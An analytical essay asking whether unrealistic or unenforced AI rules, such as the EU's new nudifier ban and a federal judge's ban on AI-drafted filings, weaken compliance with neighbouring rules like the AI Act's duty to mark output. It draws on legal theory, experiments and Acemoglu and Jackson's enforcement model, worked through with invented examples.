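# Can unrealistic AI rules erode compliance with neighbouring norms?

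## What counts as an unrealistic rule and as a neighbouring norm

Critics of strict rules often warn that a rule nobody can enforce, or that almost nobody keeps, not only fails but also makes people more careless about other rules they would otherwise have kept. This claim is relevant to artificial intelligence because legislators and companies are writing many rules at once, often for the same firms.

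*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The ban covers "nudifiers", AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026. That morning Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, tried the ten most-visited nudifier sites and could still open nine in Germany and Italy. To avoid exposing a real person, they uploaded an AI-generated photograph to ten sites. None refused it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, told NewsIreland.EU, in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), that "a ban that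 nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras".

A grace period for another rule ended on the same day. Companies whose generative AI systems were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must now mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban, and up to €15 million or 3% for failing to mark output. The question here is whether companies that see the ban go unenforced will take the marking duty less seriously.

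Nobody can know after a few days whether breaking the ban has led firms to neglect marking. That would take three findings: that firms are breaking the ban, that they are neglecting to mark, and that the first caused the second. Even the first is less certain than it looks. The person in the test photograph did not exist, so the test exposed missing safeguards but did not catch any site making an illegal image.

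### Three ways a rule can be unrealistic

An unrealistic rule is one that people widely see as unenforceable, impossible for those it binds to meet, or far from settled practice. The definition depends on what people believe because the alleged side effect does too. A firm that wrongly thinks no inspector will come may react much like a firm that is right about it. The three conditions often occur together, so it is easy to treat them as one.

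Authorities cannot yet enforce the nudifier ban everywhere. Enforcement capacity (the inspectors, courts, money and attention available to detect and punish breaches) was low in June 2026. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, reported that only eight member states had named an authority to police the AI Act, and that those eight had limited powers until national legislation was in place. Sadia Berdaï, who heads an AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that the office had the skills but not the legal authority. More states may have named authorities or passed legislation since.

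On the other two counts the ban looks realistic enough. Companies can meet it: the maker of a general image generator breaks it only if illegal images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Nor is it far from what respectable companies do. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares that most AI providers already had such measures and would face minimal costs. ("Most" leaves room. Soares noted that Grok, the chatbot on X, still generated sexualised deepfakes of famous women.)

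The best example of a rule that nobody could meet comes from an early draft of the same AI Act, which required the data for training and testing certain AI systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) calls these goals unrealistic. It questions the notion of a complete data set and points out that data go stale, so a set that met the standard on the day of training would later fall short of it. An inspector could easily have found a breach, since one mislabelled image would have been enough.

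The draft may not have demanded the impossible, although many readers thought it did. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) had already pointed out that data sets had to meet these standards only "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. The final text, in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 10*, is demanding but clearly not impossible to meet, because it requires error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible".

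Some rules are impossible to follow only for a time. The AI Act's duties for one group of "high-risk" systems, including certain biometric ones, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that would have told firms how to comply were late, as were the national authorities, and the July regulation moved the date to December 2027. High-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law now have until August 2028.

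Legal philosophers have long distinguished these failures. Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1969), describes eight ways to fail at making law, and lists laws that require the impossible separately from mismatches between the declared rule and what officials do. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2022* (2022), he argues that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule that "commanded the impossible". He makes no such argument about rules that are merely unpopular or hard to police.

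That leaves rules out of step with practice, such as one set by Christopher Boyko, a federal judge in Ohio. He forbids lawyers and people who represent themselves to use AI, other than search engines, in preparing any filing. Anyone can comply by writing the document themselves. Boyko can impose sanctions up to dismissal of the lawsuit, though he may struggle to catch a careful offender. Whether the rule is realistic is doubtful because the profession is moving towards using AI. A Middle District of Florida *Standing Order* cites the "increasing use" of generative AI in legal research and drafting, and requires filers only to certify either that they used none or that a human checked the result. One judge's remark does not measure how many lawyers use AI, so how far Boyko's ban departs from ordinary practice remains a guess.

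Lawyers and economists would use the term "compliance gap" for the difference between what a rule requires and what those bound by it do. An impossible rule always has a compliance gap, and so does a rule that is out of step with practice, but in the second case people could close the gap if they chose to comply.

### Neighbouring norms

A neighbouring norm is a different rule that shares the first one's subject, rule-maker, enforcer or addressees. The nudifier ban and the marking duty both concern synthetic media, both are in the AI Act, and both bind companies that offer generative AI, although the ban also binds users. They also have the same enforcers. Under the July regulation, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems inside the largest online platforms. National authorities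 handle most others. A small site that runs somebody else's open model would therefore answer to a national authority under either rule.

It matters whether two rules share an enforcer, a rule-maker or the firms they cover, because each suggests a different way for non-compliance to spread. If the enforcer is the same, firms that get away with breaking one rule learn something about their chances with the other. If the rule-maker is the same, non-compliance may spread through a loss of legitimacy, the belief that a rule-maker or rule ought to be obeyed whatever the penalty. If both rules cover the same firms, a firm that sees its competitors ignore one may come to assume that they ignore the other. Psychologists call this kind of belief, about what people do rather than what they ought to do, a descriptive norm.

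The courtroom ban on AI also has a close neighbour in Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The Southern District of Ohio's *Standing Order on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring anyone who files a document to certify that existing law supports the legal claims and that evidence supports the factual ones. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported that in *Whaley v. Experian*, the plaintiff admitted using AI in a court that forbids it, and his filings cited cases that do not exist. He therefore broke the AI ban and, it appears, the duty to rest his claims on real law.

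Most likely, the software invented the cases and he did not check them. For this to be an example of the side effect the critics describe, he would have had to care less about accuracy because he thought the AI ban silly or toothless, and there is no sign in the report that he thought about the ban at all.

### One hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms are subject to two rules from the same regulator. Rule A is unrealistic, while Rule B is sensible and cheap to follow. An inspector checks every firm against both rules and finds that 50 break Rule A and 30 break Rule B.

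The inspector then compares the lists. Of the 50 firms that break A, 21 (42%) also break B. Of the 50 that keep A, only 9 (18%) break B. The first group breaks B at more than twice the rate of the second, and a critic of rule A would cite those percentages against it.

Now suppose that half the firms are careless and half are careful, and that they were so before either rule existed.

| Firms | Number | Break B | Share |
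|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, break A | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Careless, keep A | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Careful, break A | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Careful, keep A | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Half of the careless firms and one in ten of the careful firms break B, and these rates are the same whether or not a firm breaks A. The two breaches are linked only because careless firms break more rules of every sort. If rule A were repealed, the same 30 firms would still break B.

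Spillover is a change in obedience to one rule caused by the state of another rule. To measure it, the inspector needs to know how many firms would break rule B if rule A did not exist or were realistic. Suppose 30 firms now break B. If 30 would have broken it anyway, there is no spillover. If only 20 would have, rule A has led ten more firms to break B. If 36 would have, rule A has done some good, perhaps by making everyone more alert. Inspections alone can't distinguish these cases, because the inspector's lists could be the same in all three.

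Spillover can also occur without any such correlation. If rule A made the regulator look foolish to everyone, breaches of B could rise by the same amount among firms that keep A and firms that break it.

Real data may also fail to show which way causation runs. *Flouting the Law* (2005), by the legal scholar Janice Nadler, discusses a 1988 telephone survey about American taxes. People who had heard of a friend, neighbour or coworker paying the tax authority more than they supposedly owed thought the tax laws less fair and were more willing to cheat in future. Nadler noted that the causation might be reversed, since someone who already means to cheat has a motive to see the authority as unfair. Both the perceived unfairness and the cheating concerned tax law, so even a firm causal result would not have shown whether the resentment affected compliance with any other law. Better evidence would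 have to come from changing rule A for some people and not others, ideally at random, or from measuring compliance with rule B before and after A changes while little else does.

### Kinds of AI rule

Rules about AI differ in who makes them and what happens to those who break them.

- Voluntary commitment: a public promise by an AI company that no law compels it to make, such as signing up to the voluntary code on marking AI content that the law firm COBALT describes in *Digital omnibus on AI*.
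- Safety framework: an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.
- Statutory duty: something the law obliges a company to do, such as assessing and reducing risks under the AI Act, which Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) describes as backed by the threat of massive fines or even bans.
- Prohibition: a law that forbids a product or use, such as the nudifier ban.
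- Export control: a government's restriction on supplying goods or technology to foreigners, such as the one that led Anthropic to shut off two new models in June 2026, as Mike Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt.

A company risks its reputation if it breaks a promise, and also a fine if it breaks a law. So lessons about enforcement from one kind of rule may not apply to another.

### An old question

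The worry is much older than AI. In 1975 the legal scholar Lawrence Friedman asked of a person who sees unfairness in one law, "how far does his disillusionment extend?" People said that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, had brought the whole legal system into disrepute, and legal scholars were saying something similar about marijuana laws. Friedman wanted to know how much respect had eroded, where, and with what consequences.

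Thirty years later Nadler searched the literature and found that judges and theorists had kept repeating the claim but nobody had tested it by experiment. She called it the Flouting Thesis and ran three experiments to test it. The thesis holds that seeing one law as unjust makes people more willing to break unrelated laws. It differs from the claim about unrealistic rules in two respects. It concerns injustice, and a rule can be unrealistic without being unjust, as the nudifier ban illustrates. It also covers laws unrelated to the first, such as those on traffic and petty theft, whereas the claim about neighbouring norms is more modest and concerns only norms close to the unrealistic rule.

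There are three competing views, and Nadler's survey of the theory touches on the roots of each. The first, which draws on the criminal-law theorists Paul Robinson and John Darley, holds that bad rules spread disobedience because they damage the law's moral credibility, its reputation for condemning only what people think deserves condemnation. The second holds that demanding rules raise standards even where many people break them, because law has an expressive effect, meaning that it influences conduct by marking what is right or normal, apart from its penalties. On this view, disobedience stays limited to the rule in question. The third, closest to the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on why people obey the law, holds that the content of a rule matters less than procedural fairness, or how fairly officials make and apply it, so careless rule-making and erratic enforcement do the damage.

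## The view that unrealistic rules spread disobedience

Many rules forbid things that do not feel wrong. For example, few people would feel guilty if their company released an AI-generated image without a machine-readable mark. A company that marks its images anyway may do so partly because it fears a fine and partly because it trusts that lawmakers had a reason for the rule. People who think that unrealistic rules spread disobedience believe that all rules depend on the same trust, so a bad rule can weaken compliance with good ones.

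The Wickersham Commission, which studied Prohibition for the US government, raised the worry that unrealistic rules spread disobedience in 1931, about alcohol laws. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli raises it about the law of war, and Robinson and Darley developed the idea most fully, for criminal law.

### Moral credibility

Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) argue in *The Disutility of Injustice* that the threat of prison does less to keep people in line than their families, friends, workmates and consciences do. They say criminal law can strengthen those influences, and that in a country as diverse as the United States it may be the only thing that reaches everyone. But in their view it works this way only while people believe it condemns what deserves condemnation.

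Without that reputation, they expect witnesses to stop coming forward, jurors to disregard their instructions, and police officers and judges to make up their own rules. They also expect a conviction to shame nobody if the neighbours don't take it as a sign of real wrongdoing, and criminal law to become less useful for building agreement about what is wrong.

The cases that matter most for neighbouring norms are those where people are unsure whether an act is wrong. A ban can settle the question for them, as long as they think that bans are usually a good guide. Robinson and colleagues point out that in a complicated society an act that looks harmless can do serious damage, so people need to respect some bans without seeing the point of them. In one case from their surveys, somebody takes an arrowhead from a historic site. A visitor might well need a law to know that this is wrong, though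 hardly anyone needs one to know that about murder.

An example with invented numbers shows how one bad rule could affect the rest. Suppose a compliance officer thinks there is an 80% chance that lawmakers are careful. If they are careful, 95% of the rules that puzzle her have a good reason behind them, and if they are careless, only half do. She would then give a puzzling new rule an 86% chance of having a good reason behind it. Now she learns that one such rule had none. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that lawmakers are careful drops to about 29%, and she gives the next puzzling rule only a 63% chance, even before reading it.

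She has not changed her mind about murder, though, or about any rule whose point she can see for herself. She also wouldn't think less of rules she attributes to someone else. So if the argument is right, spillover should be strongest among rules that come from the same rule-maker and that people follow on trust.

Robinson (2011), in *Criminalization Tensions*, compares credibility to gambling chips. Lawmakers earn chips by avoiding injustice, and reformers can "spend" them when they need criminal law to change what people think, as in the reform of rape law. On this view, an ambitious rule isn't always a mistake, but it uses up credibility, and lawmakers who have little can't sustain many such rules at once.

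Robinson writes about unjust rules, but an unrealistic rule can also lead to injustice, whether or not officials enforce it. If nobody could have met the rule, enforcing it punishes people who did their best. If the rule is far from settled practice, officials punish a few people for what most people do. Robinson and Holcomb (2022), in *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility*, list strict liability (punishment without proof of fault) and criminal penalties for regulatory breaches among the doctrines that ordinary people find disproportionate. They also think the law loses credibility when wrongdoers go unpunished, so failing to enforce a ban on something widely condemned, such as nudifiers, could damage its credibility too.

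Critics doubt that losing respect for one law makes people less willing to obey others. John Rappaport objects that nearly all the earlier studies asked whether people who disapprove of a law would break that same law. Kenneth Simons suggests that rough agreement between the law and public opinion may be enough, with disagreements mattering only beyond some threshold. Robinson and Holcomb answer Rappaport with experiments in which people who had read about unjust punishments became less willing to report unrelated offences. (Robinson's experiments and Nadler's are the main tests of the argument.) They reply to Simons that no threshold exists, because even a slight nudge in a laboratory lowers people's willingness to comply. But this shows only that a small change mattered at the volunteers' starting level of agreement with the law, and at other levels it might not.

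Their historical evidence is weaker. They say, for example, that when Americans defied orders to wear masks during the 1918 influenza, prostitution, drug use and attacks on immigrants rose too. But they do not compare cities with and without mask orders, and the country was also going through an epidemic and the end of a world war, either of which could have increased crime on its own.

### Five routes from one rule to another

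Disobedience could spread when the law loses moral credibility. It could also spread in at least four other ways, even among people who think no worse of the law than before.

People follow the example of others. Robinson and Holcomb quote a 1918 Denver newspaper report that the public had almost totally ignored the mask order and found it funny. Anyone who saw bare faces all over town learned that ignoring a health order was normal, whatever they thought of the order itself. This happens only when people can see others breaking the rule.

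Enforcement capacity can also run short. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 days of inspection a year and spends them all on one sensible rule. If Parliament adds an unrealistic rule and the regulator moves 400 days to it, inspections under the sensible rule fall by 40%, and some firms eventually notice.

People who learn to evade the law for one purpose can use the same skills for another. Under Prohibition, Americans set up illegal stills, bootlegging operations and speakeasies. A bootlegger with trucks, a warehouse and a cooperative policeman has most of what he needs to move other illegal goods. Robinson and Holcomb describe the black market that grew up in Berlin after the Soviets restricted food supplies in 1948, and treat it partly as a protest against a justice system that Berliners no longer believed in. There may also be a simpler explanation, that hungry people learned where to buy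 and the sellers stayed in business.

Lastly, fewer people may be willing to report breaches. Robinson and colleagues expect witnesses to hold back because they think the system is unjust. A supplier might hold back for a more selfish reason, because its own records would fail an inspection.

One common choice for a government stuck with an unrealistic rule is to leave it on the books and openly stop enforcing it. The likely effects of that choice depend on which of these mechanisms is at work.

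| Route | If officials openly stop enforcing the unrealistic rule |
|---|---|
| Lost moral credibility | Could go either way: no more unjust penalties, but a dead law in plain view |
| Beliefs about what others do | Probably worse, since people no longer hide their breaches |
| Drained enforcement capacity | Ends, since inspectors go back to other rules |
| Reusable skills and networks | Weaker, since evaders need fewer tricks, though they keep the ones they know |
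| Fewer reports | Ends, as far as fear of inspection was the cause |

### Why partners stop reporting

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson, in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), built a mathematical model of how governments lose the help of people who could report breaches. The 2014 working paper of the same name begins with duelling. Louis XIII of France outlawed it in 1626, and both he and Louis XIV even executed officers who took part. French officers still fought some 10,000 duels, with more than 4,000 deaths, in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. The authorities saw few duels themselves, and most witnesses were soldiers and aristocrats, for whom duelling was normal.

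Modern authorities also depend on informers. Acemoglu and Jackson cite figures from 2014 in which 42.2% of detected frauds first came to light through tips and only 2.2% through law enforcement agencies.

The model works as follows.

1. Each person has a preferred level, between 0 and 1, of some behaviour that harms others, such as evading tax. Each chooses a level before knowing who their partner will be.
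2. Chance then pairs them off. People lose out if their level is far from the one they prefer, if it is far from their partner's, or if other people's levels are high. (Two firms that both hide half of a sale from the tax office have an easier time than two firms that want to hide different amounts.)
3. The government sets a cap, and any level above it breaks the law.
4. Public authorities detect some breaches on their own. If they miss one, the partner can report it, but only if the partner has kept the law.
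5. Anyone the authorities detect, or a partner reports, pays a fine and has to come down to the cap.

In this version, a law-abiding partner always reports violations, because reporting reduces the harm and brings the two partners' levels closer together. So the risk of breaking the law depends on how many other people keep it. If everyone else keeps it, detection is certain and nobody breaks the law. But unless the fine is large, the same population can also settle into a state in which many people break the law and correctly expect others to do the same.

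From that low-compliance state, a slightly tighter cap makes still more people break the law. According to Acemoglu and Jackson, this holds only if the harm that partners do to each other is fairly small. If the harm is large, tightening the cap reduces law-breaking, because people stay within the law so that they can report others. More law-breaking also doesn't have to mean more harm, since those who still obey and those who were already breaking the law all choose lower levels of the behaviour than before. The average level can rise or fall.

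### A worked simplification

A much cruder version, which leaves out mismatch and the harm people do to each other, shows who switches. Let e be the chance that public authorities detect a breach on their own, and p the share of firms that break the rule. If the authorities miss a breach, the partner reports it unless the partner is breaking the rule too. So:

detection = e + (1 − e)(1 − p)

If e = 0.1 and one firm in ten breaks the rule, the probability of detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. If eight in ten break it, the probability falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

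Suppose the fine is €100,000 and 100 firms are subject to the rule. Ten would save €120,000 by breaking it, 70 would save €60,000, and 20 would save €10,000. A firm breaks the rule if the saving is larger than the expected fine.

| Firms expected to break the rule | Detection | Expected fine | Firms that do break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | €91,000 | The 10 with most to gain |
| 80 | 0.28 | €28,000 | Those 10, plus the 70 in the middle |

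The 70 firms in the middle switch from obeying the rule to breaking it, even though they are no greedier and the fine and the number of inspectors are unchanged. They obey when they expect ten firms to break the rule and disobey when they expect 80, and both expectations come true. The turning point is at about 44 firms breaking the rule.

Inspectors matter more when partners rarely report breaches. If the authorities were half as good at finding breaches (e = 0.05), the probability of detection would fall from 0.91 to 0.905 in the honest state, but from 0.28 to 0.24 in the other.

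The stricter a rule is, the more firms can save by ignoring it. If the rule were so mild that the 70 firms would save only €20,000, they would obey it even if all their partners broke it. If it were so strict that they would save €95,000, they would break it even if all their partners obeyed. Suppose a government tries the strict rule, sees it fail, and softens it until the saving is back to €60,000. Ninety firms would obey the softer rule if they expected few others to break it. But all the firms have learned to expect 80 breaches in 100, so the 70 keep breaking it. To get them to obey by softening the rule alone, the government would have to bring the saving below €28,000.

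### Abrupt and gradual tightening

To study change over time, Acemoglu and Jackson have each generation interact with the one before it and the one after it. People choose their level once, when young, and a new cap binds only those who choose after it takes effect. They work out the case where people care far more about matching their partners than about their own preferences, the young consider only their interactions with the old, and the chance of public detection is low but not zero.

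If the government suddenly imposes a cap far below existing practice, everyone in the next generation breaks it because they know their older partners won't report them. The older people kept the law that applied to them, so they are free to report, but doing so would force the younger partner down to a level far from the older partner's. In later generations some people do obey and report, but society still ends up in the low-compliance state.

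In another invented example, everyone is at a level of 0.5, the new cap is 0.2, the chance of public detection is 10% and the fine is 0.5. A mismatch causes a loss equal to the square of the distance between partners, and people's own preferences matter so little that the example ignores them. A young person who obeys ends up 0.3 away from an older partner, a loss of 0.09. One who ignores the cap has a one in ten chance of incurring both the fine and that same mismatch, an expected loss of 0.059, so the young ignore the cap.

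If the cap falls to 0.35 for one generation and to 0.2 for the next, each generation has to move only 0.15 away from its elders, a loss of 0.0225. Ignoring the cap would bring expected fines of at least 0.05, so everyone obeys. By the third generation 0.2 is normal, and people lose nothing by obeying.

In this example, the gradual approach depends on public authorities to enforce the rules. The older partners would report neither small breaches nor large ones, so without inspectors the young would ignore even the first step. Postponing a strict rule also doesn't make it gradual, because if a government delays it by two years and practice doesn't change in the meantime, the rule is just as abrupt when it arrives.

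On the economics site VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson give smoking as a real example. Bans spread gradually, from public places such as restaurants and cinemas to shared offices and then private ones, and attitudes changed along the way. This is consistent with the model but doesn't test it, because people were also learning more about the health effects of smoking.

### From one law to its neighbour

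Acemoglu and Jackson also extend their model from one law to two. Each person has a separate partner for each kind of behaviour, and the gains from breaking one law don't directly affect the gains from breaking the other. The laws are connected only by the assumption that anyone who has broken either one cannot report others. They argue that a firm that has evaded tax would invite scrutiny of its own records by reporting its partner's pollution.

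With that assumption, adding a very strict second law increases breaches of the first. Almost everyone breaks the strict law, so almost nobody is left to report breaches of the first, and people who used to obey the first law stop. Adding a second law about as strict as the first reduces them, because people have one more reason to obey both laws if only those who do can report a partner who behaves very badly.

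Acemoglu and Jackson apply this to the "broken windows" theory of James Wilson and George Kelling, which blames serious crime in poor neighbourhoods on tolerance of petty offences and calls for strict policing of them. The economists agree that widespread petty law-breaking can lead to serious crime, but they blame laws that make offenders of much of a community. They suggest legalising some minor offences so that more people can safely talk to the police.

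The result depends heavily on the assumption, as the 100 firms show. Call the rule that 80 of them break rule A. Rule B has the same fine, but only ten firms break it, all of which also break A. If the other 70 firms that break A would still report breaches of B, the probability that a breach of B is detected is 0.91. It falls to about 0.6 if half of those 70 stop reporting, and to 0.28 if they all do. A firm that would save €50,000 by breaking B starts to break it only when about two thirds of the 70 have stopped reporting. A firm that would save €20,000 never does. So firms can keep following a rule that is cheap to follow even when almost all of them break a neighbouring one.

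Fear of inspection is most likely to keep firms quiet where one authority enforces both rules and an inspector who comes about B would see a breach of A. It is less likely to do so where firms can report anonymously, or where the people who spot breaches are customers, employees or researchers whom rule A does not bind. For example, anyone with a browser could find out that nudifier sites were still open. Acemoglu and Jackson also relax the assumption that lawbreakers keep quiet, for a single law. With a small fine, someone who has broken the law slightly may still report someone who has broken it badly, and an amnesty for those who report greatly increases reporting.

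The assumption is least plausible for rules that are never enforced, which are the main concern of critics of unenforceable rules. If nobody is ever punished for breaking rule A, a firm that breaks it has no reason to fear an inspector and can report breaches of rule B as freely as before. Rule A can silence firms only if most of them break it and officials still punish the breaches they find.

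## The view that demanding rules raise standards and disobedience stays local

Even a rule that officials hardly enforce can change what people do. Turnout fell when four Swiss cantons abolished compulsory voting, although the fine for not voting had in most cases been less than a dollar. Losing so small a fine is unlikely to explain the drop. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, count this as one sign that law affects behaviour beyond its penalties, though nobody had measured what the Swiss thought about voting.

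Defenders of demanding rules cite cases like this and add that people who break a strict rule still judge other rules on their merits.

### Law ahead of practice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about law's expressive effect in the 1990s. Richard McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* offers two explanations of how laws could change behaviour without the threat of punishment. The first is that laws give people information. People who hear that a city has banned smoking in restaurants learn that lawmakers take the health risk seriously and that the public disapproves, and some of them change their habits. The second is that laws help people coordinate. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* gives McAdams's example of a one-way sign, which could work without fines because no driver wants to meet another head-on.

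A no-smoking sign can work in a similar way. Suppose a non-smoker in a waiting room gains 3 points of comfort if she asks a smoker to stop and he does, and loses 6 if he refuses and they quarrel. She will ask only if she thinks the chance that he will stop is more than two in three. When there is no sign, she puts that chance at one half, so she keeps quiet. A sign raises her estimate to three quarters, because she assumes the smoker has seen it too. She then asks, and smokers who expect her to ask stop lighting up. But if most smokers ignore the sign, a few quarrels will bring her estimate back down.

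In *Aspirational Laws in Action* (2023), Depoorter and Tontrup tested a ban that smokers did ignore, using a field experiment in a German bistro soon after smoking bans came in. Staff strictly enforced the ban in the main room. In the second room, the bistro could legally allow smoking by putting up a sign. On days without the sign, the ban applied there but nobody enforced it. There were ashtrays either way. Over three weekends, the researchers randomly chose which days had the sign, and a hidden device counted particles in the air.

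The unenforced ban cut the smoke by about a fifth, from an average count of 40,230 per cubic centimetre when smoking was legal to 32,117. The main room had about 4,000. This modest gain rests on three days under each rule, so a few heavy smokers on one Saturday could account for some of it.

The ban doesn't seem to have changed anyone's opinion. Non-smokers in the second room showed similarly little concern for protection from smoke on days with and without the ban. But the breaches did bother them. When smokers broke the ban, non-smokers stayed 54 minutes on average, compared with 66 when smoking was legal, and spent about a third less, although the air was cleaner. Depoorter and Tontrup suggest that people annoyed by breaches may demand enforcement, which could eventually make an ignored ban effective even if it persuades nobody. Annoyed customers might instead go elsewhere.

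### Does illegality make an act seem wrong?

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether the law changes what people think is wrong. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, describe a 1964 experiment in which the legal status of acts such as littering made no difference to how wrong people thought them. In another, from 1967, opinions moved towards the law, but they moved further towards what other students were said to think.

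*Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four newer experiments with 1,053 people, from a paper with Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. Participants read about ten acts in invented countries, such as burning a flag or abandoning a shopping cart. They rated the same act as more wrong, and the person as less moral, if the description called it illegal. This held even when the person had broken the law by accident, and when a totalitarian government had made the law. The preprint, *Between Law and Conscience*, had reported the same effect of illegality in three experiments.

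The fourth experiment is the most relevant to unrealistic rules. Some participants also learned whether local people found the act acceptable. The word "illegal" had the most influence when locals agreed with the law and no significant influence when they disagreed, as they often do with rules far from settled practice. With only 321 participants, the experiment may have missed a small effect.

*Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025), a study of 2,913 people, found that law shifted perceived norms most in ambiguous situations and less when people had other clues about what was right. Few people have a firm view on whether an AI-generated image needs a machine-readable mark, so a law could plausibly settle that question for them.

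Lane and colleagues isolated the effect of law by comparing nearly identical acts on either side of a legal limit. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.081% is practically as drunk as one with 0.079%, but where the limit is 0.08% only the first is breaking the law. If people judge the first driver much more harshly, the law must be the reason. The researchers paid people in Britain and China to rate such cases, with rewards for matching other people's ratings. Approval dropped sharply at the legal limit for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and bringing undeclared cash into a country, but little or not at all for drink-driving and speeding. Arbitrary limits with no legal meaning had no such effect. In the version published in 2023, which had 7,000 participants and now included Americans, Lane and colleagues report that laws can change norms.

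Speeding is probably the most commonly broken of those five laws, so the weak result for speeding counts against the view that widely ignored rules raise standards. Lane and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether people think offenders act deliberately and are likely to get caught.

*Law and moral order* (2018) reports that legal outcomes such as a conviction affected people's moral judgments whether or not they saw the legal system as legitimate. This fits poorly with Robinson and Darley's view that law loses its influence along with its reputation. Disagreement between authorities may weaken a rule more than a bad reputation does. *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches* reports experiments in which disagreement between lawmakers and judges weakened the effect of both.

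Opinions are easier to change than behaviour, however. Chen and Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, found that exposure to liberal court decisions made people's sexual attitudes more liberal and changed what they thought the norm was, but did not change their self-reported behaviour.

### When law has led opinion

Bilz and Nadler (2014), in *Law, Moral Attitudes, and Behavioral Change*, count American sexual harassment law as a success because behaviour that was normal in offices a few decades earlier became unacceptable. They also describe how smoking restrictions turned a matter of taste into something close to a vice. The disapproval spread to neighbouring products, and one town banned its employees from chewing tobacco at work, although chewing produces no second-hand smoke. So a strict rule can raise standards for related behaviour as well as lower them.

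But smoking bans were not far ahead of opinion when they arrived. The US surgeon general had reported the danger to smokers in 1964, and strict bans spread widely only after a 1986 report on second-hand smoke. In their earlier survey Bilz and Nadler say that bans as strict as today's would very likely have met widespread resistance before the culture changed. (Gradual tightening may have helped for the same reason.)

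School busing is a better example of law coming before public support. In the 1970s American courts ordered cities to bus children to integrated schools, against the wishes of most white parents. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the ruling persuaded few of them. Their attitudes softened after they had sent their children and found that the schools didn't collapse. In Boston the policy led to violence. If the Charlotte parents are typical, a demanding rule changes minds through compliance, and an unenforced rule has little chance to do so.

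Bilz and Nadler find no evidence that American gun laws have changed public opinion, which has barely moved over a century as the laws have tightened and loosened. They think this is because guns are part of how many owners see themselves.

### Judging rules one at a time

People can't lose respect for the law over a rule they have never heard of. According to Bilz and Nadler, most people don't know most rules of criminal law and assume that the law matches their own moral views. Most also have no strong feelings about most rules. An unrealistic rule on insider trading might therefore embarrass regulators without affecting shoplifting.

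If disobedience stays local because people don't know the rule, then the rule can't change norms either. A strict rule can change norms while disobedience stays local only if people know the rule better than they know how many others break it. That is plausible for tax, which people evade in private, but not for smoking in a bistro, where others can see it.

Even people who know about a gap may not draw wider conclusions from it. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) point out that many people who would never steal a physical object download copyrighted material illegally. They evidently don't think breaking one property rule gives them a reason to break the other. Some spillover is still possible, since theft might be slightly rarer if copyright law were closer to what people think is fair.

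Some laws are ridiculous. More than 100 American municipalities have declared themselves nuclear-free zones, and a columnist joked that anyone who brought a warhead into Iowa City would face a $500 fine. Bilz and Nadler expect no backlash when a law fails because the public doesn't take its maker seriously.

Companies are less likely than citizens to be ignorant of the rules, because they pay lawyers to know them. They may still judge each rule separately, because a compliance department goes through its obligations one by one. The cost of marking images and the likely fine for not marking them are the same whatever has happened to the ban on nudifiers.

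Some evidence suggests that people's response to one rule can affect whether they obey others. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports five experiments in which people became less willing to obey the law when authorities punished acts they morally agreed with. But this effect depends on punishment, which an unenforced rule doesn't involve.

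### What partial obedience is worth

A strict rule that many firms break can still prevent more harm than a lax rule that most obey, though critics often treat a large compliance gap as proof that a rule has failed. Suppose 100 firms each cause 10 units of harm. A strict rule that cuts harm by 80% at the 60 firms that obey it prevents 480 of the 1,000 units. A lax rule that cuts harm by 30% at the 95 firms that obey it prevents 285.

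| Rule | Firms that obey | Harm each one prevents | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 8 | 480 |
| Lax | 95 | 3 | 285 |

The strict rule prevents 195 more units, although eight times as many firms break it. It would still prevent more even if only 36 firms obeyed.

If a neighbouring rule prevents 500 units when everyone obeys it, each percentage point of obedience to it is worth 5 units. The strict rule would then lose its advantage only if it lowered obedience to the neighbouring rule by 39 points, for example from 90% to 51%, which would be a very large spillover.

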